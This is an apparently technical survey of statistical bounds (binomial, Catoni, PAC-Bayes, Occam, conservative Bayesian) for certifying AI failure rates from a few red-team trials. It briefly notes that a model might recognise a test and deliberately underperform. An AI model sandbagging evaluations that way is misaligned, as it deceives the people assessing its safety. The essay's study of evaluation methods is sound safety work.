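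The comparison at 1% is less striking than it sounds, because a clean record and a single failure both favour the safer hypothesis. In 520 trials, a model with a 1% failure rate would average 5.2 failures and a model with half that rate 2.6, so a single failure fits the lower rate better. Kaur notes this reversal, which happens once the higher rate exceeds about 0.27%. A single failure counts against the model but is weaker evidence than a clean record only when that rate is between 0.133% and 0.27%. With thirty trials, the range is 2.3% to 4.6%.

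Kaur's ratio requires choosing two failure rates to compare. Thirty clean trials cut the odds of a 10% failure rate about fivefold if the alternative is 5%, and 23-fold if the alternative is 0.1%. They cut the odds of a 1% rate by a factor of only 1.16 if the alternative is 0.5%. A developer can make its evidence look stronger by choosing rates that are further apart. The binomial tail bound needs no alternative, so it is harder to manipulate in this way. Kaur's ratio is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, if the people deciding can agree on the two rates and the starting odds.

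### Discrimination and attack success

Kaur extends the formula to expert red-teaming, where one trial is a whole campaign of attacks. Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against a model with elevated risk and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds of elevated risk ninefold. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if the two models' failure rates per prompt are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign's chance of succeeding against an acceptable model is 85% instead of 10%, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than that one. The attack success rate that red teams usually report is 90% in both cases. Kaur concludes that a procedure's value depends on how well it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones.

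That follows from the formula, but the large gains come from assuming that the model must be one of two types. If campaigns succeed 90% of the time on one type and 10% of the time on the other, three failed campaigns cut the odds that the model is the more vulnerable type by a factor of 729. The binomial tail bound on the success rate after the same three failures is 63% at 95% confidence, because it also allows for rates between 10% and 90%. If half of all campaigns succeed on a model, for example, three campaigns would still all fail one time in eight.

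Kaur's values for the two rates are illustrative, so a developer would have to measure them. To measure q₁, it can run the procedure against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Ten successes in ten campaigns would show with 95% confidence only that q₁ is at least 74%. With q₀ at 10%, one failed campaign against the new model would then cut the odds that it is dangerous by a factor of at least about 3.5. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. The failed campaign is also weaker evidence than the formula implies if the new model resisted it by recognising the test and deliberately underperforming, which the reference model may not have done.

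### What thirty cases can rule out

Thirty clean trials give very little information about failure rates far below the 9.5% bound. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts passes all thirty 97% of the time, so a clean record hardly distinguishes it from one that never fails.

Failures are more informative than clean trials about low failure rates. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of any failure in thirty trials would be only 3%. A single failure therefore refutes a claim of 0.1% at 95% confidence, and two failures refute a claim of 1%. Thirty clean trials could not establish either claim. Kaur similarly notes that a reproducible harmful output shows that the model is capable of producing it, while no number of clean trials shows that it is incapable.

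Dividing a dangerous task into steps can support a much lower limit on its success rate with few trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a test that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. The task had four milestones, and the testers started an AI agent ten times from a prepared state before each. All forty runs failed. If these had been attempts at the complete task, they would bound its success rate at 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. Because they were spread over the four milestones, they bound the chance of completing the task in a single attempt at 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600.

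The improvement assumes that an agent that reaches a milestone on its own is no more likely to pass it than one started there, whatever happened earlier. The runs provide no way to check this. Suppose that on 5% of attempts the agent finds an approach that works for all four milestones, and otherwise passes none. Each milestone tested separately then has a 5% success rate, and multiplying the four gives about one in 160,000, but the agent completes the whole task on 5% of attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which milestone estimates understated how often agents finished the full task.

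### Demonstrating very rare failures

Software engineers met the same limits decades ago. Civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a computer system met such a standard. The rule of three gives about three billion failure-free hours for 95% confidence. They preferred a Bayesian calculation, in which failures arrive at a constant unknown rate and the observer begins with no idea what it is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

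> t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would need a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine. By the same reasoning, thirty clean trials give roughly an even chance that the next thirty will be clean.

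A stronger prior shortens the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure must more or less believe in that chance before testing. They looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found little. By their formula, a team whose ten earlier products all met the standard has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it with the eleventh. Backup systems help less than one might hope, because independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A model and the filter meant to catch its mistakes could also fail on the same inputs.

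Fixing each failure as it appears brings diminishing returns too. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The common faults had shown up first, and many rare ones remained.

Proof can sometimes replace some of the testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) starts from the same figure of three billion runs to support a one-in-a-billion claim about an ordinary program. If a proof covers the inputs that make up 99.9% of use, the remaining 0.1% can be tested with three million runs. Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about proofs because a proof applies to a formal description of a system, and that description may be wrong.

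They thought it better to design the wider system so that nobody has to rely on such a low failure rate. Britain's nuclear guidelines did this by rejecting any claim that safety software had a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand, however good the software seemed, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reduction in risk. Even a claim of one in 10,000 requires 29,956 trials without a failure, about a thousand times as many as a developer with thirty cases has.

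## PAC-Bayes bounds and the best they can do

These trial counts are valid only if the developer fixed the configuration before testing it. A PAC-Bayes bound does not require this, but it gives a higher limit on the failure rate, and with only thirty trials the limit can be much higher.

### Prior, posterior and average failure rate

Suppose the output filter is a language model, and the developer has written twenty candidate prompts for it, each of which gives a different configuration of the system. The developer assigns the prompts weights that add up to 1. The weights chosen before seeing any trial are the PAC-Bayes prior, P, and the weights chosen afterwards, in any way the developer likes, are the posterior, Q. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, note that Bayes' rule need not connect the two.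 The prior doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs either. A badly chosen prior can make a Bayesian credible limit false, but it only makes a PAC-Bayes bound high.

Write p(h) for the true failure rate of configuration h, and q(h) for the share of the n trials that it failed. The bound concerns the averages of these rates under the posterior:

> p(Q) = Σ Q(h) p(h) and q(Q) = Σ Q(h) q(h).

The first average, p(Q), is the failure rate of a system that picks a configuration at random, with probabilities Q, each time a request arrives. Learning theorists call it the Gibbs risk. To compute q(Q), the developer has to run all thirty cases on every configuration that has posterior weight. For twenty filter prompts, that means 600 filter decisions, which cost little. For twenty versions of the underlying model, it means 600 full trials, which few developers could afford if each is a long agent run.

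The bound charges for the distance between posterior and prior, which it measures by the KL divergence:

> KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) log(Q(h)/P(h)).

The divergence of the posterior from the prior is zero if the developer leaves the prior's weights on the configurations unchanged. If the prior was even over twenty configurations and the posterior puts all its weight on one, the divergence is log 20, or about 3.0. If the posterior is instead spread evenly over ten of the twenty, it is log 2, or about 0.7. The divergence is infinite if the posterior gives weight to a configuration that had none in the prior, so the developer cannot use the trial results to certify a prompt that someone wrote after reading them.

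### The generic theorem and its proof

Many PAC-Bayes bounds are special cases of one theorem, which Germain and colleagues published in 2009 and Bégin and colleagues refined in 2016. It leaves one ingredient open, a convex function Δ(q, p) that measures how far an observed failure rate q is from a true rate p. Hellström and Guedj call this function a comparator. The developer chooses the prior, the comparator and δ before the trials. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

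> Δ(q(Q), p(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + log(I/δ)] / n.

The constant I depends only on the comparator Δ and the number of trials n. If K is the number of failures in n trials of a model with failure rate r, then I is the average of e^(nΔ(K/n, r)) over K, maximized over r. The upper bound on the failure rate is the largest p(Q) that satisfies the inequality, as with the Chernoff bound.

Foong and colleagues set out the proof, which starts with Jensen's inequality. A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so nΔ(q(Q), p(Q)) is at most the average of nΔ(q(h), p(h)) over configurations h drawn from Q.

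The next step, known as a change of measure, replaces this average over the posterior with one over the prior. Write E_Q and E_P for averages over configurations drawn from Q and P. For any function φ(h),

> E_Q[φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[e^φ(h)].

To see why, subtract KL(Q‖P) from both sides. The left side is then the average, under Q, of log(e^φ(h) P(h)/Q(h)). An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, and averaging e^φ(h) P(h)/Q(h) under Q is the same as averaging e^φ(h) under P. Taking nΔ(q(h), p(h)) as φ(h) gives

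> nΔ(q(Q), p(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log M, where M = E_P[e^(nΔ(q(h), p(h)))].

M is a single number that varies from one batch of trials to another. By Markov's inequality, the chance that M exceeds its average divided by δ is at most δ.

We still need to bound the average of M. The prior does not depend on the trials, so we can switch the order of averaging and average over batches of trials for each configuration separately. Each configuration's failure count is binomial with rate p(h), so the average of e^(nΔ(q(h), p(h))) is at most I, its value at the worst possible rate. The average of M is therefore also at most I. It follows that M is at most I/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, and substituting this into the last inequality completes the proof.

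The bound holds for every posterior at once because the posterior does not appear in M. In at least 95% of batches M is at most I/δ, and in all of those batches the rest of the argument is arithmetic that works for any Q. The developer can therefore inspect the results, try thousands of posteriors and keep the one with the lowest bound. But the developer cannot adjust the prior P after seeing which prompts did well, because the step that averages over trials for each configuration separately would then fail.

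### PAC-Bayes-kl and Catoni's bounds

With the binary divergence kl as the comparator, the theorem becomes the PAC-Bayes-kl bound:

> kl(q(Q), p(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)] / n.

For this comparator, the rate r cancels out of the constant, leaving a sum slightly below 2√n. Maurer's 2004 paper, *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, reduced the logarithmic term in the bound from log(2n) to log(2√n). Maurer also asked whether the bound needs such a term at all, but did not know the answer.

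Catoni's bounds, from 2007, avoid the term by using a family of comparators with a parameter β > 0:

> C_β(q, p) = −log(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))) − βq.

In the derivation of the Chernoff bound, the average of e^(−βK) over binomial counts came to (1 − p + p e^(−β))ⁿ. The first part of C_β cancels this exactly, so I equals 1 and its logarithm is zero. Solving for p(Q) gives

> p(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−βq(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−β)).

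For a fixed β, this form of the bound is lowest when the posterior Q minimises βn·q(Q) + KL(Q‖P). *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends this trade-off because it is easier to minimise than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. The best posterior weights each configuration h in proportion to P(h)e^(−βk), where k is the number of trials that h failed. With β = 2, each further failure multiplies a configuration's relative weight by about 0.135.

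### Thirty trials of a single configuration

The bounds are easiest to compare when there is only one configuration. The prior and posterior then both put all their weight on it, so the KL divergence is zero and p(Q) is that configuration's failure rate.

If the model passes all thirty trials, then under the PAC-Bayes-kl bound −log(1 − p) is at most log(2√30/0.05)/30, or 0.180, so the failure rate p is at most 16.4%. Catoni's bound with β = 2 gives 0.095/0.865, or 11.0%, and the test-set bound gives 9.5%.

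| Failures in 30 | Binomial tail | Chernoff | Catoni, β = 2 | Catoni, β = 5 | PAC-Bayes-kl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 9.6% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 17.7% | 17.7% | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 23.3% | 24.1% | 35.4% | 31.0% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 45.4% | 36.1% |

The excess in the PAC-Bayes-kl column comes from the term log(2√30) = 2.39, which is added to log(1/δ) = 3.00. This has the same effect as computing the Chernoff bound at 99.5% confidence instead of 95%. A little of the excess is avoidable. Replacing 2√30 = 10.95 with the exact constant for thirty trials, 7.55, lowers the bound after a run with no failures to 15.4%.

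The excess in Catoni's bound after a clean run comes from dividing by 1 − e^(−β). At β = 2, e^(−βK) gives a run with one failure 13.5% of the weight of a clean run, while the ideal weighting for judging a clean run would give it zero. A larger β brings that weight closer to zero but gives a much higher bound if any case fails. At β = 5, the bound is 9.6% after no failures and 23.6% after one.

With several configurations, if the developer runs the trials and then reports whichever β gives the lowest bound, that bound could be false more than 5% of the time, because the batches that make the bound false at one β may differ from those that make it false at another. The developer may instead divide δ between a few values of β. Allowing 2.5% each for β = 2 and β = 5 gives 11.6% after no failures and 20.0% after one, both worse than β = 2 gives alone.

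*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) proves a version of Catoni's bound that holds for every value of its parameter β at once. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound already implies such a version, because kl(q, p) is never smaller than C_β(q, p), but that version includes the log(2√n) term again. Picking β afterwards is known to be harmless only with a single configuration, where the result is exactly the Chernoff bound, which has its own proof.

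### The limit on every comparator

Foong and colleagues asked whether some other comparator could beat both of these. Their Theorem 4 considers one fixed set of results, with a given prior and posterior. No convex comparator gives a lower figure than Catoni's bound does at its best β, and that figure is the largest p for which

> kl(q(Q), p) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)] / n.

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without the log(2√n) term. Foong and colleagues call it the "conjectured" PAC-Bayes-kl bound because nobody has proved it valid.

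They prove the theorem with convex conjugates, but a shorter argument shows why it holds. Fix a true rate p and an observed rate q. Because Δ is convex, it lies on or above its tangent line at q. Let c be the slope of that line, and put the line in place of Δ in the average that defines I. The average of e^(cK) is (1 − p + pe^c)ⁿ, so

> (log I)/n ≥ Δ(q, p) − [cq − log(1 − p + pe^c)].

The maximum of the expression in square brackets over all slopes is kl(q, p), so Δ(q, p) can exceed kl(q, p) by at most (log I)/n. Wherever a comparator is larger than kl, its constant therefore raises the right-hand side of its bound by at least the difference, so it can never exclude a failure rate that the conjectured bound allows.

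In practice the developer has to choose the comparator before seeing the results. Corollary 3 shows that no comparator chosen in advance gives a tighter bound than the conjectured one, averaged over possible batches of trials. To see how close a comparator could get to this limit, Foong and colleagues learned one using a small neural network that represents convex functions, with thirty trials and δ = 10%. One test mixed two equally likely results, an observed rate of 2% with a KL divergence of 1 and an observed rate of 5% with a divergence of 2. A Catoni bound with β near 2 came close to the limit. Another test used rates of 30% and 40% with divergences of 1 and 50. In that test the PAC-Bayes-kl bound was tighter than every Catoni bound, and the learned comparator gave a tighter bound than both.

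Hellström and Guedj explain why kl keeps appearing. The best comparator for a given family of outcome distributions is the Cramér function, which describes how quickly an unusual average becomes less likely as the number of trials grows. For pass-or-fail outcomes, this function is kl. They extend the result to losses with no upper limit, such as costs in dollars, again up to a logarithmic term.

When the posterior equals the prior, the conjectured bound becomes the Chernoff bound, which is higher than the binomial tail bound after one or more failures. So no comparator can turn the generic theorem into the binomial tail bound. After one failure in thirty trials, the lowest bound the theorem could give is 17.7%, while the binomial tail bound is 14.9%. After no failures, both are 9.5%, but a developer could only approach that figure by choosing a very large β in advance and accepting a useless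 bound if the model failed. PAC-Bayes therefore offers no improvement over the binomial tail bound for a model fixed before testing.

### The Occam bound for a short list

A developer with a short list of configurations can use the Occam bound, a simpler way to choose among them based on the trial results. The developer gives each configuration h an error probability of P(h)δ, where P(h) is its prior weight, and computes a binomial tail bound for it at that level. The prior weights add up to 1, so the chance that any of these bounds is false is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, and the developer can ship whichever configuration it prefers. The developer can test every configuration on the same thirty cases, because adding up error probabilities does not require the errors to be independent.

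With twenty filter prompts and equal prior weights, each prompt's bound has a 0.25% chance of being wrong. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 18.1% for a prompt that passes all thirty trials and 24.3% for one that fails once. A team that tests all twenty prompts and ships one with no failures can publish 18.1%, but not the 9.5% that would apply to a single prompt fixed before testing. An uneven prior helps if the developer can guess in advance which prompt will be shipped. If that prompt gets half the weight and the other nineteen share the rest equally, passing all thirty trials gives a bound of 11.6% for that prompt and 19.8% for any other.

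A PAC-Bayes posterior can also put all its weight on one configuration h. Its KL divergence is then log(1/P(h)), and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound matches a Chernoff version of the Occam bound except for an extra log(2√n) term. For a prompt with no observed failures, chosen from twenty, the extra term raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 18.1% to 24.4%.

PAC-Bayes does better when many configurations perform well. Suppose ten of the twenty prompts pass every trial and the other ten fail one trial each. Spreading the posterior evenly over the ten clean prompts gives a Catoni bound of 13.4% with β = 2. The best posterior puts about 88% of its weight on the clean prompts and 12% on the others, which lowers the bound to 12.9%. Including the slightly worse prompts helps because it keeps the posterior closer to the prior. The Occam bound for any one clean prompt is still 18.1%, but it applies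 to that specific prompt, while the 12.9% applies to a prompt drawn at random from the posterior.

PAC-Bayes also covers continuous families, such as all settings of a neural network's weights. A continuous prior gives each setting zero probability, so the developer cannot use the Occam bound without first reducing the family to a list.

### Two open problems

Foong and colleagues end with two questions. The first is whether, for any distribution of datasets, some comparator reaches the conjectured PAC-Bayes-kl bound on average, and if not, how close one can get. Showing that one does would prove the conjectured bound valid and settle a question Langford raised in 2002. The second is whether any PAC-Bayes bound reduces to the binomial tail bound when the posterior equals the prior. The generic theorem cannot produce such a bound, so finding one would require a different method of proof.

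Both problems still appear to be open in late 2026. Hellström and Guedj stressed in 2023 that the conjectured bound had no proof. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (October 2026) still states the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with log(2√n). *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) replaces the KL divergence with a different measure of how far the posterior is from the prior. The new measure is never worse than the KL divergence in order of magnitude and is sometimes better. But such an improvement can leave constants and logarithms unchanged, and with thirty trials those account for most of the excess. The paper leaves open whether its bounds are the best possible.

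Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, come closest to a solution on the face of it, since they announce bounds without the log(2√n). For a finite list of configurations they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every configuration h satisfies

> kl(q(h), p(h)) ≤ [log(1/P_min) + (α/(α − 1)) log(1/δ)] / n,

where P_min is the smallest prior weight on the list and α can be any number above 1. As α grows, the factor in front of log(1/δ) approaches 1, and no other logarithm remains.

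With equal prior weights, though, the limiting formula is the Chernoff version of the Occam bound, as Guan and colleagues point out. With unequal weights it is worse, because it applies the smallest prior weight to every configuration. After a run with no failures, the favourite prompt, which has half the prior weight, would get a limit of 19.8%, compared with 11.6% from the Occam bound. The proof uses only the configuration with the largest gap between observed and true failure rates, so the final bound contains no posterior, and a developer cannot tighten it by spreading posterior weight over several good configurations.

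The paper's experiment does not test general posteriors either. It used fifty candidate classifiers with equal prior weights, samples of 100 to 1,600, and a PAC-Bayes bound restricted to one classifier at a time. The new bounds were mostly lower, but the Occam bound already applied in that setting. The result gives a new derivation of a known bound but does not resolve the question about general posteriors.

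### From a random draw to one deployed model

A limit on p(Q) only loosely constrains the failure rate of any one configuration. If two prompts share the posterior equally and their average failure rate is 10%, one may never fail and the other may fail 20% of the time. The developer could instead deploy the system with a configuration drawn at random for each request, but Leblanc and Germain (2025) object in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* that many uses require consistency. A breast cancer diagnosis, for example, should not depend on which classifier the software happened to pick. Random filtering is also weaker against an attacker who can resend a blocked request, because each attempt gets a new draw.

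The most direct way to bound a single configuration's failure rate is to divide the average by that configuration's weight. Configuration h contributes Q(h)p(h) to the average p(Q), so p(h) is at most p(Q)/Q(h). This works if one configuration has nearly all the weight. In the example with ten clean prompts, each has a weight of only 8.8%, and dividing 12.9% by 8.8% gives a limit above 100%.

Some "disintegrated" PAC-Bayes bounds apply to one configuration that the developer draws once from the posterior and keeps, which gives users consistent behaviour. But *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) points out that the model is still drawn at random, so the developer cannot pick a preferred configuration or draw again if it dislikes the first.

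The developer could also run all twenty filter prompts on every answer and let them vote, weighted by the posterior. The vote lets a harmful answer through only when prompts with at least half the weight do so. On each such answer, a prompt drawn at random from the posterior would fail at least half the time, so the vote's failure rate is at most 2p(Q). This raises the bound from 12.9% to 25.9%, well above the Occam bound of 18.1% for a single clean prompt, and the developer has to pay for twenty filter calls per answer. Voting also needs outputs that can be counted, such as "allow" and "block", so it is hard to use with twenty chatbots that each word their replies differently.

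The factor of two is a worst case, and Leblanc and Germain show what determines the true figure. Let a be the average failure rate of a random draw on the cases that configuration h handles safely, and b its rate on the cases where h fails. Then p(Q) = b·p(h) + a·(1 − p(h)), and therefore

> p(h) = (p(Q) − a) / (b − a).

If p(Q) were 12.9%, a were 2% and b were 70%, the failure rate of h, p(h), would be 16%. The closer the other configurations come to failing on exactly the same cases as h, the closer p(h) is to the average, p(Q).

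To certify p(h) this way, the developer also needs lower limits on a and b. Estimating b requires cases on which h failed, and a configuration that passed all thirty trials has none. The version of the bound that estimates a and b from the trials also holds only if the developer picked h beforehand. For majority votes, Leblanc and Germain replace the estimates with limits that follow from the voting weights alone. On standard classification tasks, this gave bounds for single classifiers up to twice as tight as those from earlier methods, though the classifiers were sometimes less accurate.

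For neural networks with a continuous posterior over their weights, a natural choice of single model is the one at the posterior's mean. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) converts a bound for a model drawn at random from the posterior into a bound for the mean model by adding a term for the difference between them. A list of twenty prompts has no mean, so a developer who wants to ship one of them is better off using the Occam bound from the start.

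## Using development data as the prior

Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds are lower when the prior favours the configuration that is eventually chosen, and development data can help a developer guess which one that will be. In *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2006) showed how to do this for support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with a boundary. The standard prior for these classifiers favoured no boundary over any other. Instead, they trained one classifier on r of their m training examples and centred the prior on it. They then trained the final classifier on all m examples, but counted its errors only on the m − r examples that had not been used to set the prior, which are called the risk set.

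The posterior can be trained on every example, though this might look like cheating, because only the prior has to be independent of the cases on which failures are counted.

A developer with a list of filter prompts can do the same. It runs every prompt on the development data, gives more prior weight to the prompts that did well, and records the weights. It then runs the prompts on the risk set and uses both sets of results to decide what to ship. In the bound, n is the size of the risk set alone.

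Taking the prior's cases out of the risk set can tighten or loosen the bound. Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, note that the KL divergence falls but so does n, and that the net effect depends on the dataset. Ambroladze and colleagues saw both outcomes. On their largest dataset, with 7,400 examples, using half the training examples for the prior cut the bound from 21.2% to 10.9%. On the smallest, with 569, the best version cut it only from 33.4% to 30.6%. A version that moved the prior a short way towards the trained classifier raised it to 39.8%, because the smaller risk set loosened the bound more than the slightly better prior tightened it.

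*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2020) gives an example in which even a prior chosen with full knowledge of the true distribution leads to a useless bound. The trained model varies so much from one dataset to another that no single prior is close to all the possible results. A prior built on the early part of the data gives a useful bound because that part narrows down where training will end up.

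### What the prior may depend on

The prior may use anything known before the risk set's results. The development cases don't have to be independent or resemble deployment, so they can include old logged failures or attacks kept because they broke an earlier model. Misleading cases make the bound higher but don't invalidate it. The risk set's cases, however, must be independent draws from the distribution specified in the certificate.

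| Choice | May use development results? | May use risk-set results? |
|---|---|---|
| List of configurations | Yes | No |
| Prior weights | Yes | No |
| δ, and β in Catoni's bound | Yes | No |
| Which cases form the risk set | No, if both sets come from one file | No |
| Posterior, or the configuration to ship | Yes | Yes |

A team invalidates the bound if it revises the prior after seeing the risk set. Suppose it has eight configurations and, after thirty trials, gives half the prior weight to whichever one passed them all. It would then publish an upper bound of 11.6% on that configuration's failure rate. If all eight fail 12% of the time, independently of one another, at least one will pass all thirty trials in 16% of batches, so the team will publish a false bound in 16% of batches.

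Moving cases between the two sets afterwards is just as bad. Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues (2012) warn in *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* that the choice of cases for building the prior "can not be optimised". Suppose a model fails one trial in thirty, and the team reclassifies that trial as development data. The model passed the other 29, so the formula now bounds its failure rate at 9.8% instead of 14.9%, although the model has not changed.

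The same applies to the proportions of the split. If a team tries several and reports the one with the lowest bound, the bound has to account for that choice, usually by adding log J to the KL divergence for J options. Ambroladze and colleagues considered twenty combinations of split and prior, and calculated that choosing among them would add only 0.0053 to the right-hand side of the bound on their smallest dataset. With thirty cases it would add 0.1, which raises the zero-failure bound from 9.5% to 18.1%. Requiring 95% confidence adds the same amount, since log(1/0.05) is log 20.

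Overlap between the sets is harder to spot. Suppose ten of the thirty cases are rewordings of attacks that the team used to tune the filter. The filter blocks those ten whatever its true failure rate, so thirty cases without a failure contain at most twenty informative trials, which support a bound of 13.9%. Repeats do harm if someone copied them from the development file, but an occasional repeat that the scenario generator produced by chance does not, because users will meet such repeats at the same rate.

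### Ways to relax the rules

If a team has two sources of development data that favour different configurations, it can build a prior from each and average them. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues prove that mixing J priors equally adds at most log J to the KL divergence obtained with the best of them. If one prior gives the configuration eventually selected 50% of the weight and the other gives it 2%, the mixture gives it 26%. After thirty trials with no failures, the Occam bound is then 13.5%, compared with 11.6% if the team had known to use only the first prior.

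The same paper also has a method that keeps every case in the risk set. A prior may depend on the true data distribution, because the distribution does not change with the sample. Nobody knows the distribution, so the method estimates the prior's centre from the sample and adds an allowance for the error in that estimate. This allowance shrinks only as 1/√m, so the method is poorly suited to thirty cases.

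*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* goes further and lets the prior come from the risk set itself. The algorithm that picks the prior must be differentially private, meaning that changing any one case hardly changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. This also suits large datasets better, because an algorithm that depends so little on each case cannot learn much from only thirty.

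### A good record does not help a fixed model

Suppose a developer has only one configuration, and it passed 300 development cases before the thirty trials. The best prior puts all its weight on that configuration, so the KL divergence is zero, and thirty clean trials give a bound of 9.5% on the failure rate. The bound would still be 9.5% if the model had failed half of the development cases, because development data affects the bound only through the choice between configurations.

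The bound makes no assumption about where the development cases came from, so it doesn't treat them as evidence about the failure rate. If the 300 cases were independent draws from the same generator, and the team froze the model before running them, the developer could have planned to count them as trials. With 330 clean trials, the bound is 0.9%. Cases that helped the team choose the model can also count if the team had already fixed the list of configurations. With eight configurations, an even prior and results for all eight on every case, 330 clean trials give an Occam bound of 1.5%. Cases that led someone to write a new prompt or patch a filter cannot count in this way.

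Safety engineers use earlier evidence differently, through a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies to self-driving cars. The method needs little more than one statement of belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%", whereas an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution for the failure rate. Of the many prior distributions that fit the statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

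Let ε be the target failure rate, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and L the limit that the developer wants to claim, which must be at least ε. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the failure rate is at most L is at least

> θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ].

The least favourable distribution assumes that a good system has a failure rate of exactly ε, the highest rate that counts as good, and that a bad system has a rate barely above L, the limit beyond which a system counts as bad. A test with no failures is least able to distinguish good systems from bad ones at these rates.

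With ε = 1% and thirty clean trials, a developer who starts out 90% confident can claim a limit of 3.4% with 95% probability. The limit rises to 10.3% if the starting confidence is 50%, and to 16.6% if it is 10%. So earlier evidence counts here if it justifies the starting confidence. But the 3.4% limit depends on that confidence, so it is not a certificate, and neither is the credible limit from a Beta prior.

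In 2013 human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, a classical test needs 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues' method needs 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident. No amount of driving supports a limit below the target ε, here a hundredth of the human rate, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

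A failure can raise the limit more than it would in a classical test. After one failure, the least favourable distribution changes to one in which the good system almost never fails, so the method also needs a floor for the failure rate. With a floor of 0.1%, one failure in thirty raises the limit from 3.4% to 18.7%, which is above the 14.9% from the binomial tail bound.

Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much driving a new version needs, given an old version's record. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor's prior belief that the old version was safe was stronger than the belief that the new version is no worse. AI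 developers often argue that a release is a small update to a tested model, and this calculation shows how sure they would have to be that the update is no worse before relying on the old model's record.

### Eight configurations and thirty cases

Suppose a developer has eight configurations and thirty red-team cases, and ships a configuration that failed none of the cases used to test it. The bound on its failure rate depends on how the developer chose that configuration.

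| How the developer chose | Bound used | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| From development data, then tested on all thirty | Binomial tail | 9.5% |
| After all thirty, winner had half the prior weight | Occam | 11.6% |
| After all thirty, even prior | Occam | 15.6% |
| On fifteen cases, then tested on the other fifteen | Binomial tail | 18.1% |
| After all thirty, winner had half the prior weight | PAC-Bayes-kl | 18.4% |
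| After all thirty, even prior | PAC-Bayes-kl | 22.0% |

The best option is to choose the configuration using the development data and keep all thirty cases for the test. This takes only thirty runs, compared with 240 for testing all eight configurations on every case and 135 for splitting the cases.

The fourth row is for a team that has no development data and must use some of the thirty cases instead. Even if fifteen cases identify the best configuration perfectly, the remaining fifteen give a limit of 18.1%. An even prior, which encodes no knowledge, gives 15.6% because it keeps all thirty cases in the risk set. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* gives √2 as the factor by which splitting a dataset in half loosens a bound. This is right for bounds that shrink as 1/√n, but the factor is nearly 2 for the zero-failure bound.

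The team could use each half of the data twice. Wu and Seldin describe a "forward" and "backward" scheme in which each half builds the prior for the other, and the final posterior averages the two results. In a test-set version, the team chooses one configuration on each half, tests it on the other half, and deploys a random mixture of the two configurations. Each bound gets half of δ. If neither test finds a failure, the upper bound on the mixture's failure rate is 21.8%, which is worse than the bound from a single split.

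### The break-even rule

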